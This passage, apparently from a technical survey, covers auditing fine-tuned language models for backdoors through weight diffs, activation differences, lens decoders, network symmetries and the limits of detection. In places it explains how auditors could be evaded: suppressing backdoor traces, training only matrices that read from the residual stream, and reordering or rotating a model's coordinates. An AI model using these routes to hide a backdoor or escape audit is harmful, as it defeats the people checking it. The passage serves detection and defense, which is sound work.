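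Mixing in one unrelated text for every ten training examples removed much of the trace, and with equal amounts no agent averaged a grade above 2. In Llama-3.2-1B, the smaller amount also made the model learn the false facts less well. Ordinary chat tuning, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace.

Minder and colleagues therefore warn that narrowly trained test models may be poor substitutes for models with broader fine-tuning. A method that succeeds on the narrow models may be detecting a side effect of repetitive data. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) supports this warning, finding that how easily interpretability methods can read a test model depends strongly on how researchers trained it. The same concern applies to the adapters of Goel and colleagues, because the models used to train and test them each had a single topic.

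Some later studies try to get more information from activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a model trained to turn activation vectors into sentences. Applied to the difference between two models' activations, this method identified the secret word for most of the word-game models, but it did worse than the Activation Difference Lens on models trained on harmful advice. *The Illusion of Expertise* (2026) extends the causal test to models that process images. It estimates the trace from images without coherent content, such as random noise, and subtracts it while the model runs, using random directions and traces of other subjects as controls.

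For broad fine-tunes, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) learn a set of interpretable features that together approximate how training changed the MLPs (*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*). They studied a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and traced the model's habit of writing words like "wait" to only about 2.5% of the features. Those features relied largely on computation already present in the base model, so an auditor would have to look at the base model as well as the diff to explain the habit.

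### Weights and activations on the same backdoors

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* compares the weight-based and activation-based approaches on the same models. It decodes the top four directions uᵢ of each diff into words, so an auditor doesn't need traffic that contains the trigger. The simplest decoder, the logit lens, applies the model's final normalization and output matrix to a direction and ranks the tokens by score, ignoring what later layers do to the direction. A more elaborate decoder, the J++-lens, first multiplies the direction by a matrix that estimates the effect of those layers from derivatives averaged over ordinary text.

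The researchers trained five kinds of backdoor into Qwen3.5-4B, one of them in two ways. They also made a suppressed version of each by penalizing words associated with the backdoor when the prompt lacked the trigger. The table gives results for a backdoor that makes the model bring up whales. Each number is the best rank of a whale-related word among 72,558 tokens, so 1 is ideal.

| Method | Ordinary backdoor | Suppressed version |
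|---|---|---|
| Weight diff, logit lens | 28 | 17 |
| Weight diff, J++-lens | 1 | 1 |
| Activation difference, logit lens | 131 | 13,983 |
| Activation difference, J++-lens | 2 | 368 |
| Output probabilities | 1 | 8,582 |

In 11 of the 12 settings, reading the weight diff with the J++-lens put a relevant word among the first ten. The activation and output methods depend on a trace in ordinary text, and the penalty removes most of it. But the weight-based method uses only the matrices that write to the residual stream, so an attacker can avoid it by training only the matrices that read from the stream.

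These ranks are for comparing methods, since a real auditor wouldn't know which word to look for. A relevant word also doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. The researchers trained control models on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers. For a LoRA backdoor that switches off refusals, words such as "illegal" and "harmful" ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The words showed that training had affected refusals, which was true of both models.

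### Changing the coordinates of one or both models

The three methods respond differently to function-preserving transformations. The table is derived from the methods' formulas, except for the effect of reordering hidden units in the fine-tuned model, which *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* tested for weight and activation differences.

| Change | Singular vectors of the diff | Trained adapter | Activation differences |
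|---|---|---|---|
| Both models' streams rotated alike | same result | fails unless converted | same result |
| Both models' hidden units rescaled alike | can change | distorted unless converted | same result |
| Only the fine-tuned model's hidden units reordered | fails | fails unless converted | same result |
| Only the fine-tuned model's stream rotated | fails | fails unless converted | fails |

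Suppose somebody folds the normalization gains of both models and rotates their residual streams by the same orthogonal matrix U. The diff of a matrix that writes to the stream changes from Δ to UΔ. As in the lineage tests, the singular values stay the same, and each direction uᵢ becomes Uuᵢ. The activations rotate too, so every cosine is unchanged and the monitor flags the same texts. The activation difference δ becomes Uδ, but the output matrix now contains Uᵀ, which undoes the rotation, so the logit lens gives the same words. The J++-lens also works if its matrices are converted to the new basis.

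Other invertible changes generally alter the diff's singular values, even if both models undergo the same change. For example, rescaling the hidden units of a gated MLP multiplies the diff of its down projection on the right by a diagonal matrix. Suppose this diff has rows (2, 0) and (0, 1). Its singular values are 2 and 1, and its main direction is (1, 0). In both models, dividing the second unit's row in the up projection by 10 and multiplying its column in the down projection by 10 changes the diff's rows to (2, 0) and (0, 10). The singular values are now 10 and 2, and the main direction is (0, 1). A change of basis between the value and output matrices can also change the singular values and main direction of the attention diff.

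Low-rank diffs are partly protected from rescaling, because multiplying a matrix on the right by an invertible matrix doesn't change the space its columns span. A rank-1 diff keeps its single direction u₁. A rank-8 adapter's top eight directions still span the same space, though the individual directions can change. A full fine-tune can have thousands of directions, and rescaling can push an important one out of the top 20. Balancing the base model and applying the same factors to the fine-tuned model would give every auditor the same starting point.

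Activation differences avoid this problem because rescaling inside a block doesn't affect the residual stream. But if both streams are multiplied by the same positive number, δ is too, so the auditor has to choose the scale of δ again before inserting it into a model.

A LoRA adapter is tied to the coordinates of the base model it was trained on. If the residual stream is rotated by U, for example, the adapter's update to a matrix that writes to the stream must change from BA to UBA. Rescaling makes some of the adapter's effects too strong and others too weak. If a hidden unit's up row has been multiplied by 10 and its down column divided by 10, the adapter's change to the down column has ten times the intended effect, while its change to the up row has a tenth.

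This happens whether or not the base has also been re-expressed, because the method never subtracts the base. Goel and colleagues trained and tested each adapter on fine-tunes of one fixed base, and *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the same setup, defining every training model as the base plus a diff. An auditor who knows the transformation can convert the adapter exactly. Training a new one for Qwen3-4B would mean repeating 4,660 fine-tunes. By Goel and colleagues' figures, those would cost about $75 in computing time, and training the adapter would add to that.

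Re-expressing only the fine-tuned model distorts weight diffs the most, because the base weights no longer cancel. As calculated earlier, a random reordering alone gives a relative distance of about 1.41. If the fine-tune's relative distance is 0.015, it contributes only about 1% of the resulting diff's norm, and the top singular vectors mainly describe the shuffled base. In tests reported in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, reordering hidden units prevented the weight-based methods from detecting the backdoor, but activation and output comparisons still detected it.

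Activation differences fail in turn if only the fine-tuned model's stream is rotated. If h is the base's activation and h + δ the fine-tuned model's, the measured difference becomes

U(h + δ) − h = Uδ + (U − I)h

For example, let h be (10, 0) and δ be (0, 0.5). A quarter turn takes the fine-tuned activation from (10, 0.5) to (−0.5, 10). The measured difference from h is then (−10.5, 10), which is 29 times as long as δ.

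Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that shuffling hidden dimensions defeats their monitor, but point out that the unusually large diff would reveal the shuffle. An auditor would then know that someone had changed the coordinates, but not what the fine-tune taught. To find that out, the auditor can first align the suspect model with the public base, which restores the original order of the units exactly and undoes a rotation up to rounding error. The auditor can then apply all three methods in the base's coordinates.

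## What weights alone cannot settle

An auditor can fold the normalization gains, rotate two models' residual streams into the same basis, match their heads and hidden units, and balance their paired matrices. Even then, the two models can compute the same function with different weights, and a small difference in their weights can make them behave very differently on some inputs.

### Equivalences at special weights

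Some function-preserving changes exist only when the weights have particular values. In a layer of relu units, most of them involve units that the network doesn't need:

- An inactive unit, like the first unit of the damaged two-unit network, has outgoing weight 0, so its incoming weight can be anything.
- A constant unit has incoming weight 0 and only a bias. The term 3 relu(0 · x + 2) always equals 6, so the output bias can absorb it.
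- Duplicate units have incoming weights and biases that are positive multiples of each other. For example, 2 relu(4x) + 3 relu(x) equals 11 relu(x), and so does a relu(4x) + b relu(x) whenever 4a + b = 11.
- Canceling units are duplicates whose contributions add up to zero, as in relu(4x) − 4 relu(x).

Such units also allow networks of different widths to be equivalent. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) creates wider copies of a network either by adding units with arbitrary incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, or by duplicating a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies.

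Relu networks have one more kind of equivalence, which comes from the identity relu(z) − relu(−z) = z. Reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights and bias changes the output by a linear function, and the changes from several units can cancel. For example,

relu(x + 1) + relu(1 − x) = relu(−x − 1) + relu(x − 1) + 2

Both sides equal 2 at x = 0 and 4 at x = 3. Neither side has an inactive or duplicate unit, and no reordering or positive scaling turns one into the other.

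Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, proves that no other symmetries are possible with one hidden layer. The proof also gives a test for whether two single-output networks are equivalent. The auditor first combines their units into one network that computes the difference between their outputs. The auditor then removes inactive and constant units and merges duplicates. The two networks are equivalent if nothing remains, or if the remaining units form pairs with opposite incoming weights and biases, and the pairs' linear terms and constants add up to zero.

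For almost all weight settings, the only equivalences are reordering and positive scaling, but the exceptions are easy to overlook. A lemma in *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) gives conditions that should rule out any further equivalence, yet Ramakrishnan gives a three-unit network that meets them and still has one.

Inactive, constant and duplicate units can occur with any activation function, so they can also occur in a transformer's MLPs. In a gated MLP, the weights of two units with the same gate row can be changed in even more ways without affecting the output. Any invertible 2 × 2 matrix can mix their up rows if its inverse mixes their down columns, just as in the value and output matrices of an attention head.

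### Equivalences that come from depth

In deeper relu networks, extra equivalences are not confined to special weights, as Grillo and Montúfar showed. One cause is that a later layer can hide what an earlier layer does. Consider a network with one unit in each of two hidden layers:

relu(relu(x + b) − 1 − b)

For every b above −1, this equals relu(x − 1). The first unit becomes active at x = −b, but the second unit's output is still zero there, so the location of that point doesn't affect the network's output. So b can vary continuously without changing the function, even though the network needs both units.

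*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) constructs networks in which the function computed by each pair of consecutive layers determines that pair's weights, up to reordering and scaling, but the function computed by the whole network does not determine its weights even up to those changes. An auditor who checks such a network one pair of layers at a time will miss these additional equivalences, in which different weights compute the same function. For a class of three-layer networks known as bottleneck architectures, the paper describes all the equivalences at generic weights and gives an efficient test.

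No complete description exists of the weight transformations that preserve a whole transformer's function. Kozyra and Bronstein state that every reordering their compiler derives from a model's code preserves the model's function, but that other transformations may also preserve it.

### The difficulty of exact comparison

An auditor could try to test directly whether two networks compute the same function, without listing symmetries. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) shows that this problem can be solved in polynomial time for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, but is coNP-complete for any fixed number of hidden layers greater than one. Given an input on which two networks differ, anyone can quickly confirm the difference, but unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can decide in every case whether such an input exists.

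Allowing a tolerance doesn't make equivalence easier to verify in the worst case. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) shows that deciding whether the outputs of two ReLU networks stay within a given distance of each other is also coNP-complete. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) shows that deciding whether two such networks give different top answers on some input is NP-complete.

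Nearly redundant units cause a similar problem. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, studies tanh networks with one hidden layer. Finding the smallest network that computes exactly the same function is fast, since it takes little more than sorting the units and merging those that match. But Farrugia-Roberts proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether changing every weight by at most ε could produce a network that needs only r units.

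The hard part is choosing which units to merge. Suppose ε is 0.1 and two units have the same bias and incoming weights of 1 and 1.2. A simple greedy method that starts a group at 1 keeps both units, because 1.2 is too far away. Moving both weights to 1.1 would allow a merger. With many units, each possible merger can rule out others, and the problem becomes covering points in a plane with as few squares as possible.

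These are worst-case results. Farrugia-Roberts warns against overstating them, because many practical instances of NP-complete problems are easy. The greedy method is fast and gives a valid upper limit on the number of units needed. Farrugia-Roberts also cites Casper and colleagues, who found many units with weak or correlated outputs in trained networks and could remove them with little loss of performance.

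### Agreement on the inputs that matter

Auditors usually care about a limited set of inputs, on which many more weight changes leave the output unchanged. Zhao and colleagues distinguish symmetries that preserve the output on all inputs from relaxed ones that preserve it only on some of the data. For example, if the network relu(2x) + 3 relu(−x) receives only positive inputs, the second unit's outgoing weight, 3, can take any value without changing the output.

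More generally, adding a matrix E to a weight matrix W does not change the layer's output for any input x where Ex = 0. If the layer's inputs span only 1,000 of 4,096 dimensions, each row of W can change in the other 3,096 without affecting the output. If the inputs have small components in those dimensions, moderate changes to W there have little effect.

No fixed list of symmetries can include these changes, because they depend on the inputs as well as the architecture. An auditor also wouldn't want to remove them all. A model with a well-hidden backdoor is nearly equivalent to a clean one on ordinary inputs, so a method that treated the two as identical would discard the difference the auditor is looking for. The output divergence discussed earlier measures agreement only on a stated set of inputs.

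### Why bounds from weight distance are too loose

In principle, a mathematical bound could fill this gap by guaranteeing that a small diff has a small effect on every input. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, proved one for relu networks with d layers and no biases:

change in output ≤ e · B · (‖W₁‖ · … · ‖W_d‖) · (‖U₁‖/‖W₁‖ + … + ‖U_d‖/‖W_d‖)

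Here e is about 2.718, B is the maximum length of an input, and Uᵢ is the change to the matrix Wᵢ. The norm is the spectral norm, a matrix's largest singular value. The bound holds if no layer changes by more than 1/d of its norm.

Suppose a network has 32 layers of spectral norm 2, inputs of length at most 1, and a fine-tune that changes each layer by 1%. The bound is then

2.718 × 1 × 2³² × 0.32 ≈ 3.7 billion

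Even a better proof would need more information about the network to reduce this number much. In a chain of 32 single relu units, each with weight 2, an input of 1 gives an output of about 4.3 billion. Raising every weight by 1% increases the output to about 5.9 billion, a change of 1.6 billion. Layers in real networks don't all amplify the same direction like this, but an auditor can't rule it out from the layer norms alone.

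For transformers, the available figures are even less useful. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, limited the weight norms of their models during training so that they could bound the factor by which a change in the input could change the output. For a model with 145 million parameters that matched an ordinary model's accuracy of 39.4%, the bound was 10²⁶⁴, but the largest activation on 393,000 tokens was 160. Forcing the bound below 10 reduced accuracy to 21.2%. The bound concerns changes to the input, but the same amplification affects weight changes, because a change in an early layer reaches the output through all the later ones.

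*A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) gives a better bound by multiplying the weights along each path from input to output. In the two-unit network with weights (2, −1, 1, 3), the path products are 2 and −3. Setting the first outgoing weight to 0 changes them to 0 and −3. For inputs between −1 and 1, the bound on the change in output is |2 − 0| + |−3 + 3| = 2, which is exactly the change at x = 1. Rescaling a unit doesn't change the products, so the bound on the difference between a network and its rescaled copy is 0.

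However, this bound doesn't cover attention, and it applies only if no weight changes sign. The auditor also has to match the order of the units before using it. In a deep network, the bound adds up the absolute changes along all paths, even when their effects on the output would cancel.

### A limit on backdoor detection

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, under stated assumptions, nobody can reliably tell some backdoored models from clean ones, even with full access to the weights.

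The proof applies to a restricted class of feedforward networks and does not show that ordinary backdoors, planted through the training data, are undetectable. Bogdanov and colleagues note that most other work on backdoors is empirical and offers no such guarantee. Weight-based detectors found many ordinary backdoors in the TrojAI competition, although some failed when the test models differed from the training models. Still, the theorem means that no weight test can rule out every possible backdoor in every kind of network.

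### What lies outside the weights

Two systems with identical weights can behave differently because the weight file is only one part of a deployed system. An operator can write a system prompt that makes the model recommend one company's products. The effect may resemble that of fine-tuning, but the weight diff is zero. A search tool that returns pages only from approved sites also changes the model's answers. The inference code controls token sampling and can attach a LoRA adapter or send some requests to another model.

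Quantization at serving time can enlarge or erase a diff. Suppose the serving software rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of 0.5. Weights of 0.24 and 0.26 become 0 and 0.5, so their difference grows from 0.02 to 0.5. Weights of 0.26 and 0.74 both become 0.5, so their difference disappears. A behavior can therefore appear only in the quantized model or only in the full-precision one. The auditor should test the quantized model with the software that will run it.

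### Evidence that fills the gaps

Other evidence can answer many of the questions that weights leave open.

| Evidence | Gap it closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic hash of the declared base | Which exact file to use as the reference model | Whether the audited model really descends from it |
| Declared list of transformations | Which differences come only from a change of coordinates | Undeclared edits smaller than rounding error |
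| Training records | Which data and settings produced the diff | Whether the records are complete and true |
| Behavioral tests | What the deployed system does, including its prompts, tools and quantization | Inputs that nobody tested |
| Activation tests | Internal changes that don't show in the outputs | Changes that appear only on untested inputs |

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the code, and finding another file with the same code is infeasible. A hash of the audited file lets the auditor check later whether the operator is still using that file. But swapping two hidden units changes the hash, so a hash can't identify a copy disguised this way.

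If a supplier declares the transformations it applied, the auditor can do a simple check instead of a difficult search. For example, if the supplier states that it folded the gains, applied a particular rotation and split one hidden unit in two, the auditor can apply the same steps to the base and compare the result with the delivered file. This works even for equivalences that no general test could find efficiently. For a fine-tuned model, the auditor can reverse the steps and subtract the base, which leaves the fine-tune, any undeclared edits and rounding error.

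Training records help an auditor because different datasets can produce similar diffs. They also contain the settings needed to calibrate a backdoor detector. If the supplier kept intermediate checkpoints, the auditor can rerun the training from one checkpoint and compare the result with the next, allowing for small numerical differences between runs. A supplier who published hashes of the data and checkpoints during training would find it harder to alter the records later.

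Behavioral tests should run on the complete system, because that is what users will use. Activation tests need access to the model's internal values, but they can reveal a change even when the outputs look normal.

### The case for white-box access

White-box access lets an auditor examine a model's weights and activations, while black-box access only lets them send inputs and read outputs. An auditor with the weights and the serving software can also run every black-box test and use the hash to confirm which model is being tested. An auditor with only a remote connection can't tell whether the operator has substituted another model.

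White-box access also makes some searches much more efficient. Trigger inversion, for example, can use gradients instead of trying random prompts. In tests by Minder and colleagues, an agent learned more about narrow fine-tunes from activation differences alone than from sending the models 50 messages. The lineage tests based on the order of hidden units also need the weights.

The undetectability theorem limits black-box audits at least as much as audits of the weights, because a model's outputs depend only on its weights, its inputs and the software that runs it. If a backdoored model's weights are statistically almost indistinguishable from a clean model's, an auditor who sees only outputs can't tell the two models apart any better than one who has the weights. Suppliers may have good reasons not to hand over their weights, such as the risk of theft. The auditor can then run the tests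 on the supplier's machines, provided the auditor controls the testing software and can check the hash of the file it loads.
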